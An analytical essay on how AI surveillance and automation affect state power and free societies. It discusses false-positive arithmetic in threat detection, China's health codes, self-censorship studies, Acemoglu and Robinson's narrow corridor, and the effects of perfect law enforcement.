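The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, the base rate, meaning the share of the population who are threats, is ten in a million. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time, both for threats and for harmless people. On average it flags 9.9 of the ten threats, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is therefore a threat. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same test would produce 14 million false flags, which the police could either ignore or investigate at great expense.

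People also change their behaviour when they learn what a system detects. A model trained on last year's protests may rely on signs that this year's organisers no longer give, so the police have to keep retraining it.

Officials distort the data as well. Local officials have reason to hide incidents if their superiors reward calm, and may report threats that do not exist if their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell the technology can exaggerate its accuracy. A risk score based on such data looks precise, so leaders may trust it more than a vague report from a police chief. In his work on legibility, Scott similarly worried that officials would mistake their simplified records for the society itself.

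Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's health codes. Under the zero-covid policy, people had a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some had to quarantine because of a red code that nobody explained and that they had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, bank customers in Henan province tried to travel to protest after a corruption scandal and a run on their banks. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

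That November, protests against lockdowns broke out in many cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, and some made political demands. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until it provokes a backlash and leaders then abruptly loosen it.

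The case only partly supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument. The health codes existed to control infection, and economic strain also pushed the government to abandon zero-covid. The officials in Henan knew whom they wanted to stop, so their action was not a statistical error. The system let them stop those people remotely, which is evidence of how much power a government has over people it can already name. The November protests are better evidence for the argument, because they spread despite some of the heaviest surveillance in the world.

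Anastasopoulos and Lian's other main case is Iran. After nationwide protests began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it in public. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. By their account, the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Cameras can identify protesters, but that is of limited use when there are too many to arrest, so the government still needed people who were willing to shoot.

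### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more processing power cannot change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a single test with a 1% error rate, but the police can use different evidence to check the people it flags before arresting anyone. Doctors do the same when they follow a positive screening test for a rare disease with a second kind of test.

Suppose the second check is also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It clears 99% of the harmless people who remain, leaving about 100. A third such check leaves about one.

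| Checks that flag the person | Threats remaining | Harmless people remaining | Chance that a remaining person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Before any check, the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 99,999. Each check flags 99% of threats and 1% of harmless people, so every flag multiplies the odds by 99. Three flags multiply them by 99³, or about 970,000, which raises them to almost 10 to 1.

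Independent checks are hard to achieve. If half of the 10,000 harmless people look suspicious for a reason that affects every check, such as living with an activist, no number of checks will reduce the mistakes below 5,000. A government that can combine bank payments, travel records and private messages has a better chance of finding independent evidence than one that runs several models on the same camera footage. But even different sources overlap, because a person's job and friends affect what they buy, where they go and whom they write to.

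Some predictions depend on evidence that does not exist yet. A person who will organise a protest next year may have no plan to do so today, and may form one only after losing a job or seeing a friend arrested. With more data, a government could tell that such a person is more likely than others to organise one, but it could not be nearly certain.

The labor needed to check alerts is a more temporary obstacle. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if humans have to review the alerts, the system loses much of its speed. At an hour per person, reviewing 14 million false flags would take about 7,800 officers a full year. A large police state could manage that once, but not every week.

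Advanced AI could do most of the reading that surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) observes that state surveillance systems already use abilities that are widely available in language models, such as classifying text, analysing social networks and picking out names. Automating review would lower its cost and let a government investigate many more of the people it flags, but a second AI checking the same messages could easily repeat the first one's mistakes.

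Opponents who adapt may be a more lasting obstacle than false alarms. Suppose they change their behaviour so that each independent check catches only half of them. The people flagged by all three checks would still include about one harmless person, but on average only 1.25 of the ten threats, so the government would miss almost nine in ten. However, organisers who stay hidden also find it harder to recruit strangers.

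The police can also usually start with a much smaller group than a million unknown people. Suppose they want to find ten organisers among 1,000 people at a rally. The same 99% test would flag about ten organisers and ten others, because the base rate is now 1%. Facial recognition can supply the list of people at the rally. According to an Amnesty International statement carried by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, Moscow police visited dozens of participants at home in the days after an April 2021 rally for the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

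Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that a government will always have to trade one kind of error against the other, but better AI could let it reduce one kind with a much smaller increase in the other. This would most help a government that faces a small number of opponents who cannot easily hide. If a large part of the population is ready to protest, opponents are no longer rare and false alarms matter less, but there are more real opponents than the police can arrest.

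### When mistakes matter less to the ruler

A ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people may be satisfied with a poor test. In the original example, the police would be wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people they punished. Yet the test would still be a powerful deterrent, because it catches an opponent 99% of the time and a harmless person only 1% of the time. If the punishment costs a person H, opposing the government raises their expected punishment by

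(0.99 − 0.01) × H = 0.98 × H

A cautious person would have nearly as much reason to stay loyal as if the police never made mistakes. This incentive does not depend on how rare opponents are. A test that looks for rare opponents can be grossly unjust to the people it flags and still deter almost everyone else, as long as opponents run a much higher risk than loyal citizens do.

Mild punishments make this easier, because a government can impose them widely without filling its prisons. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. It gave officials throughout the bureaucracy a simple computer program containing the list. The earnings of the people on it later fell by 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. The government did not need AI to do this, because it had a record of what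 people had done and officials willing to act on it.

Rules that require human review may not prevent careless punishment either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found that human oversight can become meaningless when the people who use a system do not follow its rules.

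Even a ruthless ruler has reasons to care about accuracy. Xu notes that large-scale, indiscriminate repression can bring foreign sanctions, damage the economy, provoke mass protest and divide the elite. Such repression also deters opposition less effectively. If the chance of punishing a harmless person rose from 1% to 60%, the term in brackets would fall from 0.98 to 0.39, and staying loyal would offer much less protection. The government in Tehran accepted these drawbacks in January 2026 when it thought its survival was at stake. For everyday control, a government gains more by making people believe that it can tell friend from enemy.

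### Fear and hidden opposition

People may censor themselves because of surveillance they only imagine. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a government can frighten more people than it can watch by advertising its AI as all-seeing. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Bentham's prison, and expect it to weaken when people see the system fail. But citizens who lose faith in the system's accuracy may fear it more, since it might flag them by mistake.

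*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) measured the effect of reminding people that the government might be able to see what they did online. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan took an online survey about sensitive subjects, including the deadly suppression of protests there in January 2022 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before answering, some read the reminder, others read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither.

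The reminder made people 3.3 percentage points more likely to leave sensitive questions unanswered. The effect was 6.1 points among those who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else, perhaps because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. The assurance of privacy had no detectable effect. These effects are small, but they come from a few lines of text shown to people who already lived under surveillance. The experiment measures how much a reminder adds to their caution, and the control group may have been holding back too.

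Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than a human informer. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) compared the two in an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce people's trust in one another or the regime's perceived legitimacy. Xu's explanation is that with digital surveillance, no person intrudes on anyone's private life. Carrozza and colleagues suspect instead that constant monitoring and censorship wear down trust in government over time. A single experiment on students cannot settle this, especially since they may have been reluctant to criticise the regime.

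The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing in public a view one does not hold in private. It makes ordinary opinion polls hard to interpret in an autocracy, because a high approval rating could reflect real support or fear. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that 70% support Xi, though no respondent has said which statements they agree with.

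Two online surveys used this method in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi, 91% said the government worked for the people, and 86% said China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, the figures were between 65% and 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government, and just over 50% for the system. Of the respondents who said directly that they would not protest, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but in the list experiments, nearly 40% of all respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting.

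Other research finds smaller gaps. One list experiment put the exaggeration of trust in China's central and local governments at 5 to 14 percentage points, and an earlier one with in-person interviews found none. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments and did find that people hid their views, but its online sample was younger, richer and more urban than the country as a whole. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) points to experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when they thought the Communist Party was involved in the survey.

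List experiments can overstate support, because someone who fears online monitoring may hide an opinion even in a list, or understate it, because people may count carelessly when a list is longer. The 2020 results suggest that a majority of Chinese people supported their government and that many others were pretending to. The perceived legitimacy recorded by an ordinary poll in such a country therefore partly reflects fear, and whether fearful acceptance can give a government any right to rule is a separate question.

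Preference falsification can make a government look secure until shortly before it falls. Kuran used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed unexpectedly in 1989. Imagine ten people who all oppose their government but differ in how many others must protest before they will join. The first needs no company, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. The first person's protest brings out the second, then the third, until all ten are in the street. The police can prevent this without changing anyone's private opinion. If they arrest the first person in advance, nobody protests. If they merely frighten the second into waiting for two others, the first person protests alone.

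Arresting a few people could have a large effect, as Xu's theory implies, but the resulting calm would reveal little about what everyone else thinks. Fear also makes surveillance less informative, because frightened people stop saying what they think. Xu suggests that governments therefore have a reason to hide repression, so that people keep revealing themselves. An AI that reads private messages could learn more about discontent than any pollster, but it would still have to predict how people would act once others were already protesting, which many of them may not know.

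## Does AI favour an overbearing state or a failing one?

Police can use AI to read private messages, but journalists can use it to search government records, and tax evaders can use it to hide their income. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI could therefore endanger a free society by making the government either too strong for people to control or too weak to govern. Their argument builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of the narrow corridor.

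### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book The Narrow Corridor, Acemoglu and Robinson picture a country's history as a path on a graph. One axis is the power of the state, roughly what it can enforce, collect and provide. The other is the power of society, or how well people can organise and hold the state to account. Following Thomas Hobbes, they call the state Leviathan. A despotic Leviathan dominates society, and an absent one is too weak to keep order. A shackled Leviathan, which is strong but restrained by a strong society, occupies the corridor between them. Robinson told Prospect, a British magazine, that the state dominates society in China, while society more or less dominates the state in Yemen and Lebanon.

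People can lack freedom even where there is no state. The MIT News article *The permanent struggle for liberty* explains that stateless communities often limit violence through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms. A state can protect people who break those customs, but people then need a way to restrain the state.

Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting contest the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice has to keep running to stay in place. (Mann uses the Red Queen to illustrate something else.) They cite Charles Tilly's research on Britain between 1758 and 1833, which found that as the state raised more revenue and hired more staff, people who had protested about local grievances began to form national associations and make national demands.

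*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models this formally. An elite invests in state capacity, and society invests in its ability to act together. Both investments make the country more productive, and each improves that side's chance of winning the struggle over policy. When the two sides are evenly matched, a little more capacity could decide who wins, so both keep investing, but a side that is far ahead has less reason to. States in the corridor therefore end up with the most capacity, even more than despotic states. Capacity is also harder to build at first and easier after a threshold, so a side that has fallen behind struggles to catch up.

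Small initial differences can therefore have large effects. Prussia and Switzerland both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire in 1600, but Prussia became despotic while Switzerland developed a capable state that answered to its people. Montenegro resembled Switzerland in its mountains and clans, yet had no effective state until the twentieth century.

The model also implies that the effect of AI depends on where a country starts as well as on what the technology does. An AI system that finds unpaid tax might lift a weak state into the corridor by giving it money for courts and schools. In a country where state and society are evenly matched, the same system might push the state into despotism.

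### Putting countries on the graph

The book describes many such paths but does not plot them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models score 12 countries, decade by decade up to 2020. For each decade, a model listed the main events and trends, then scored state and society from 0 to 10 in light of its earlier scores.

One model put India inside the corridor in 2020, with about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state. It put Lebanon well below the corridor, with 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state after civil war and economic collapse. Iran ended above the corridor. Iranian society's average score across the models peaked in the 1970s, when mass protest brought down the Shah. It then fell sharply as the new revolutionary government consolidated power, and the state's score rose past 8.

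The four models agreed moderately well about when and how countries moved. Their agreement was roughly 0.7 on both axes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, they may share mistakes because they were trained on similar texts. The prompts also named *The Narrow Corridor*, and one model's notes on Britain in the 1830s included the comment that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example of life in the corridor. When a model's score matches the book, the model may just be repeating what it learned from the book.

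Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. Changes in the power of society correlated fairly well for some countries, at 0.66 for China and 0.60 for Iran. Changes in state power often barely correlated, at 0.04 for France and 0.07 for Britain. One reason is that V-Dem's measure of state power covers only control over territory, which hardly changes in an established state.

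Scores like these help researchers apply the theory consistently and find disputed cases. Songhori expected Zambia to count as a weak state, for example, but the models put it in the corridor because power has changed hands peacefully there since 1991. The scores cannot show that the corridor exists, because Songhori drew its edges as an illustration rather than estimating them from data. The scores also stop at 2020, so they are at most a baseline for measuring the effects of advanced AI.

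### Officials, agencies and voters

Bullock and colleagues consider AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They examine its effects on individual decisions, whole agencies and how citizens tell the government what they want.

AI could make some decisions fairer. The US tax agency uses software to automatically open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to check. This is partly why claimants face a high audit rate, which falls especially hard on Black single mothers. More capable AI could disregard a poor family's trivial mistake and analyse a rich person's complicated return.

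People need to know why a decision went against them and who is responsible for it. A government cannot punish an AI system as it would an official. If many agencies use the same underlying model, one flaw could cause bad decisions in all of them before local supervisors could respond.

A capable model does not automatically make a government more capable. In a trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for following up.

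Changes to whole agencies could be more far-reaching. In a traditional welfare office, a caseworker meets the claimant and has some discretion over how to apply the rules. In a system-level bureaucracy, as Bullock and colleagues call it, a central system makes the decisions, and few or no officials deal with individual cases. Until now this has suited routine work that needs little judgement. Advanced AI could extend it to almost everything an agency does, with one system making copies of itself for each task. Alternatively, a government could keep its existing offices and hierarchy and put an AI agent in each post.

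Bullock and colleagues expect either design to make decisions faster and more predictable. Agencies could share information and settle disputes more easily, and they might carry out a legislature's instructions more faithfully than human officials do. The danger is that a few people could control all of the systems, which Bullock and colleagues think is the natural outcome unless governments deliberately give many people a say in how they work. Separate offices would not prevent this if the same person could instruct the AI in every one of them.

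The most ambitious proposal for voters is the digital twin, an AI model of one citizen's political views that could vote or comment on that person's behalf. Few people have time to study every bill, and Bullock and colleagues think a citizen who lacks the time could reasonably use a twin as a proxy if it represented their interests 99% of the time. Citizens could then tell the government far more about what they want, and elected representatives might mainly oversee the system.

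Even 99% accuracy may not be enough in a close vote. Suppose 50.5% of voters favour a measure. It gets 50.49% and passes if the twins' mistakes are equally common on both sides, but gets 49.5% and fails if all the mistakes go against it. Someone who could bias the twins slightly could therefore decide close votes while each citizen's twin still seemed reliable. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their political voice may lose the chance to participate meaningfully in governing themselves.

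AI could also summarise what citizens write to their government. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* points out that every summary omits something, which affects what officials learn. It recommends that summaries preserve disagreement and that people be able to trace a summary to the original comments and challenge it. These safeguards would help with digital twins too, although a person who has never thought about a bill has no original opinion to check the twin against.

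### Hiding from the state

AI could make society more legible, in Scott's sense, with much less labour than it once took. By Page's figures, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near its end, which together made about one for every 60 inhabitants.

Bullock and colleagues argue that AI will also help people hide from the state. It could design financial arrangements too intricate for an inspector to follow, or invent convincing false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also generate more activity than a government can interpret, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. The government would then need better AI to keep track, which would give people a reason to find better ways to hide. Bullock and colleagues call this a legibility arms race.

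Digital money has already strengthened state control in some ways and weakened it in others. Electronic payments leave records that cash does not, and have helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Bitcoin records every transaction publicly but does not name the people involved, so criminals can use it to launder money.

Some people will be better able to hide from the state than others. An employee whose salary goes through a bank is easy to tax, while a rich investor or a criminal network can pay for elaborate concealment. A government can also ban tools for hiding or require official identification online, but law-abiding people are the most likely to comply. The race between surveillance and concealment could therefore leave ordinary citizens exposed while the people most able to harm them stay hidden.

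Bullock and colleagues hope that privacy-enhancing technologies can avoid the choice between an overbearing state and a failing one. Some of these technologies let a person prove one fact, such as that their income is low enough for a benefit, without revealing the rest of their record. They also suggest letting the authorities break this privacy in well-defined circumstances. That would protect people only if someone independent could stop the authorities from inventing new ones.

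### Citizens who use AI against the state

Page hopes that voters will use AI to check politicians' claims, and an experiment he cites offers some support. About 3,000 people investigated political questions, and those who used AI learned more and became better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from ordinary internet searches, so the experiment does not show that AI gives voters an advantage they previously lacked. AI agents that worked through years of speeches and budgets without being asked might help more.

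AI can also check what politicians do. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor to examine the expenses of members of parliament. Its software, Rosie, picks out suspicious claims and publishes them for anyone to inspect.

*‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real* (2026) argues that citizens can now hold officials to account almost continuously, by posting videos and documents and by using AI to analyse what the government publishes. It also argues that millions of people sharing posts can make even ill-intentioned governments admit mistakes, although political scientists often dismiss sharing a post as an empty gesture. Its examples include the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and the outcry after US immigration officers killed American citizens in Minneapolis in early 2026.

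These methods work best where citizens already have some power. Rosie needs expense claims to analyse, and exposure matters only if voters, prosecutors or colleagues will act on it. A government can prevent both the analysis and the response by hiding its accounts and censoring the internet. AI may therefore strengthen society most in countries already in the corridor, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies.

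The same tools can also distort democracy. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes campaigners who use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and warns of the harm. Signatures are useful evidence of public support partly because they are hard to collect. If AI makes this easy, a well-funded group could force votes on questions that few people care about.

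### Private power and the absent state

The danger is a failing state, or absent Leviathan, if private actors adopt AI faster than the government does. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents and outperform traditional institutions. People might turn to these organisations for things the state used to provide, and the state's perceived legitimacy would fall along with its relative power. Hostile groups could also use AI to manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency. Bullock and colleagues note that an AI agent had already found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software.

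Governments can also use AI to defend themselves, and many can restrict who has access to the most dangerous systems. A rich state with skilled engineers could repair its software soon after learning of a flaw, whereas a poor one might leave its tax records exposed for months. Private AI is therefore most likely to bring down states that are already weak, unless they can buy enough AI to compensate for their weaknesses.

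So far, there is more evidence that AI has strengthened some states' control than that it has made others fail. Beraja and colleagues, for example, measured an effect of police AI on unrest in China, but Bullock and colleagues offer no comparable measurement of AI weakening a state. Part of the reason may be that police contracts are easier to study than hidden crime.

### Where do companies belong?

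Companies are hard to place on a graph with two axes. An AI company could strengthen the state by selling it surveillance tools, or restrain it by refusing to. It could also gain power over both citizens and the government, which neither axis would measure.

Page's hopeful scenario depends on this missing relationship. He says AI agents must serve the individual who uses them, and that competition and transparency must limit companies' influence over what the agents tell people. If one company supplied most voters' AI, a strong and active society could be getting its facts from a single source. Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator*, lists alternatives to commercial AI, including Apertus, a public model in Switzerland. A public model reduces dependence on companies, but it could make people more dependent on the state unless they can inspect it and run it themselves.

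Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose four actors instead of two: people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. They track economic and physical power, the authority to make rules, and power over what people know and which stories they believe. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They do not mean that the system is conscious or should have rights.

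Adding enterprises to the framework seems clearly worthwhile. Treating AI as a separate actor is useful when nobody fully controls a system, but could mislead when someone does. If a police chief sets the threshold for a risk score, calling the software an actor may help the chief avoid blame. Having four actors also makes it harder to say whether a society is getting freer, because power can shift among them in several ways at once.

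### Does the theory predict anything?

"State" and "society" are broad categories. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson should break them down and address examples that contradict their thesis. American history shows why this matters. In Songhori's models, the United States stays in the corridor, but Acemoglu and Robinson say its federal government failed to protect slaves, and later Black citizens, from violence and domination. Slaveholders were a powerful part of society, and their ability to resist the federal government did not make the people they enslaved any freer.

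In *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, McCloskey adds that they confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones and neglect ideas. Two countries with equally strong states and societies might use AI very differently if people in only one of them believed that the government should not read private messages.

McCloskey also criticises Acemoglu and Robinson's enthusiasm for an ever bigger state. A review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, similarly stresses that a country can stay in their corridor only if the state and society both keep gaining power. For AI, this suggests giving citizens better tools whenever the government gets them. Another option is to ban the government from using some tools, so that citizens have less to keep up with. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that a state restricted too much cannot protect anyone, but that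 is a weak argument against banning one use, such as scoring citizens for disloyalty.

The theory can also become circular. If a country turns despotic, someone can always say that its state had been too strong for its society. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the strength of both before they know the outcome.

Acemoglu and Robinson make three testable predictions. State capacity should eventually be greatest where state and society are balanced. The longer a country has been despotic, the harder it should be to leave despotism. And if two countries with equally strong societies get the same boost to state power, the one whose state was already stronger should be more likely to become despotic. Researchers could test the third prediction by comparing countries that buy similar police AI.

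Advanced AI could falsify the first prediction. In the model, a despotic elite has less reason to build capacity because its people no longer compete with it. But a government that can buy capacity from abroad, or have AI build it cheaply, may not need that competition. If despotic states became better than inclusive ones at providing services as well as at policing, one of the theory's central claims would be false.

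Testing this will require better measurements. Researchers often measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of national income, which ranges from nearly 50% in western and northern Europe to under 10% in many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A government that took most of its income from a few AI companies might score well on this measure even if it could not run a village school. The following signs would help show which way a country was moving.

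| What to observe | The state is becoming overbearing | The state is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxes** | Revenue rises while taxpayers lose influence over spending | More people and firms successfully hide their income |
| **Courts** | Officials ignore rulings against the government | Officials try to enforce rulings but cannot |
| **Public records** | The government withholds data that citizens could check | The government no longer has reliable data |
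| **Security** | Police stop peaceful protests before they begin | People pay private firms for protection the state used to provide |

In a country that stayed in the corridor, the government would get better at collecting taxes and enforcing the law, while citizens still won cases against it and removed leaders they disliked. A country could also show signs from both columns, for example if its police stopped every protest while its largest companies hid their profits. Its position on Acemoglu and Robinson's graph would then depend on whether one measured the state's power over protesters or over companies.

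## Would perfect enforcement of the law harm a free society?

A free society needs a government that can enforce its laws, but no government has been able to enforce all of them. Most people who speed, drop litter or cross against the lights get away with it. AI could change this by watching camera footage and checking records continuously at little cost. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to make governments stricter about minor offences and lead them to observe more of people's lives. The extreme case is perfect enforcement, in which a government punishes or prevents every breach of the law. Would that be bad, even without the errors that real surveillance makes?

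### Seeing offences and preventing them

Enforcement by detection leaves people able to break the law but ensures that the authorities see and punish every offence. Enforcement by design makes the offence impossible. A speed camera is a tool of detection, while a device that keeps a car below the speed limit enforces the limit by design.

In October 2020 Tesla released driving software that could roll slowly through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The law requires a full stop, but human drivers often roll through when a junction is empty, and police officers can let them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the software did this only if, among other conditions, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, visibility was good, and no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians were detected nearby. Tesla knew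 of no related crashes, but after two meetings with the regulator in January 2022 it agreed to disable the feature in up to 53,822 cars.

Bullock and colleagues use this recall to illustrate perfect enforcement. They argue that once cars drive themselves, regulators can see every rolling stop, and the leniency that human drivers enjoy disappears. The recall report contradicts their claim that the software learned the habit from human drivers, and describes a feature that Tesla designed and owners could switch on. The regulator could therefore object to the feature without catching any car using it. Tesla's remedy was a software update that removed the option, which is enforcement by design. Such remedies can fail. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with its self-driving software, partly because they might not come to a complete stop.

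Drones are a simpler example of enforcement by design. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) describes geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of closed airspace near airports. Nobody has to identify the pilot, prove an offence or decide on a fine. But the pilot also has no chance to justify crossing the boundary in an emergency, such as when someone is drowning on the other side.

### Laws written with leniency in mind

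Legislators have always written laws knowing that the police will miss most offences and overlook many others. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that enforcing the same laws perfectly would make them much harsher than anyone intended. In an earlier experiment, they found that a system checking a typical driver's speed continuously could issue more than 500 tickets in a one-hour commute. The route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none. A fine that is reasonable for an occasional offence would ruin a driver who received it 500 times in one commute.

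One proposed remedy is to keep enforcement deliberately inefficient. Enforcement involves surveillance, analysis and action, and a government that automates one of these would preserve human judgement or delay in another. In Modesto, California, a red-light camera company sent a police officer about 40 possible violations each morning. He rejected about a fifth of them, giving drivers the benefit of any doubt. Iowa City went further and drafted a rule against automated traffic enforcement unless an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket in person.

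Hartzog and colleagues wrote about software that applied fixed rules mechanically. Advanced AI could consider a driver's circumstances as well as an officer can, and legislatures could rewrite laws to suit exact enforcement. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) discusses a proposal of this kind by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. Under their proposal, a computer turns a general goal, such as road safety, into "micro-directives", which are instructions for each person. One driver might get a speed limit of 51.2 mph on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m., based partly on the driver's twelve years of experience.

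Such a law would need less leniency because it would already take circumstances into account. But Günther objects that people who each receive different instructions cannot easily put themselves in one another's place, so they lose solidarity. Better AI could also make the law harder to challenge, even if less harsh, because people may struggle to contest their instructions. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* compares this problem with that of breathalysers. US courts have found serious flaws in these devices, yet defendants have often been unable to examine the software that produced the evidence against them.

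### What disobedience reveals

Custers worries that perfect enforcement would hide the signs that a law has become unfair. He compares legal change to evolution, in which the members of a species best suited to their surroundings tend to leave more offspring. A species with more variation therefore has a better chance of surviving when conditions change. In law, disobedience and lax enforcement provide the variation, and legislators and judges decide what to keep. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many later repealed them.

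Custers concedes that most lawbreaking, like most mutations, does no good, and that evolution does not necessarily improve things. He does not discuss another weakness in the comparison, which is that a legislature, unlike a species, can plan its changes. It can test a new rule in one city or copy a neighbouring country, so a society could have legal variation without lawbreaking. But lawmakers have little reason to test a rule that would benefit people most voters despise.

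The history of gay relationships in the United States shows how undetected lawbreaking can help change the law. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes how many people first saw these relationships as immoral, then came to accept them while they were still illegal, before they became legal. Until 1961 every state outlawed sodomy, even in private homes. The police raided bars and arrested men in public places, but they could seldom see into bedrooms, so many couples lived together for years. As more of them told their friends and families, more Americans knew a gay person, and public opinion gradually changed. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws, in 13 states.

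Suppose that from 1961 a network of sensors had reported every offence. Couples whose relationships were illegal could have faced arrest soon after they met. Many would have separated, and others would never have begun a relationship. Those who stayed together would have had criminal records, which could cost them their jobs. Relatives would have known few settled couples, and the people with most reason to campaign would have been in prison or afraid of going there. Society would have found it especially hard to accept these relationships before they were legal, because acceptance depended on people living in ways the law forbade.

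People can argue against a law without breaking it, so Schneier on Security goes too far in concluding that progress becomes impossible if surveillance prevents such experiments. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in 1961 as part of a general revision of its criminal code, before the gay rights movement had much influence. The Supreme Court case also began with an offence that the police detected. In 1998 officers in Houston answered a false report of a man with a gun, entered John Lawrence's flat and arrested him and Tyron Garner for having sex. Undetected offences had helped to change public opinion, but the two men could challenge the law in court only because they had been caught and convicted.

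### Breaking the law in public

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law, on grounds of conscience, to change a law or policy. Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people whose lawbreaking was morally justified. Custers explains that disobedience may be necessary when the procedures for changing laws are as unfair as the laws themselves, as they were under apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation in the United States. The people who suffered under those laws often had to disobey before anyone would negotiate with them. Accepting punishment also shows how strongly someone objects to a law, which an ordinary vote does not.

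Perfect detection would not have stopped Rosa Parks from refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955. The driver saw her refuse and called the police, and her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. But if the bus had made it impossible for her to stay in the seat, there would have been no offence, no arrest and no charge for her to contest, though she could still have protested.

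Detection could weaken civil disobedience in other ways. Protesters often have to plan in private, and police who read their messages could arrest the organisers before a protest. Automatic punishment could also remove a source of pressure on the authorities. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, so many demonstrators accepted arrest that they filled the city's jails. If the city had been able to take fines automatically from demonstrators' bank accounts, it could have punished them all without needing jail space.

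Custers would let police officers and judges depart from the rules if they explained why, though he does not propose a legal right to break the law, which he calls a contradiction in terms. Such discretion could spare a harmless jaywalker a fine, but it would do little for protesters whom the government was determined to punish.

### Losing the use of judgement

Günther's main concern is that people would lose practice in moral judgement if machines made them comply with the law. A driver who reaches a speed bump still decides to slow down, but an automatic limiter takes that decision away. He argues that people follow a law properly by understanding what it requires and choosing to obey, and that others can hold them responsible because they could have done otherwise. If machines made these choices, people might eventually lose the ability to criticise laws, which citizens of a democracy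 need because they are supposed to make the laws as well as obey them.

Günther gives no evidence that automatic compliance has weakened anyone's judgement, and people who live with locks and fences can still think about whether theft is wrong. He admits that it would be hard to object to devices that prevent speeding or drunk driving, and treats the problem as one of degree, which seems right. A driver with a speed limiter still has many other decisions to make, but someone instructed on every act with legal consequences would have far fewer, even if they were free to ignore the instructions.

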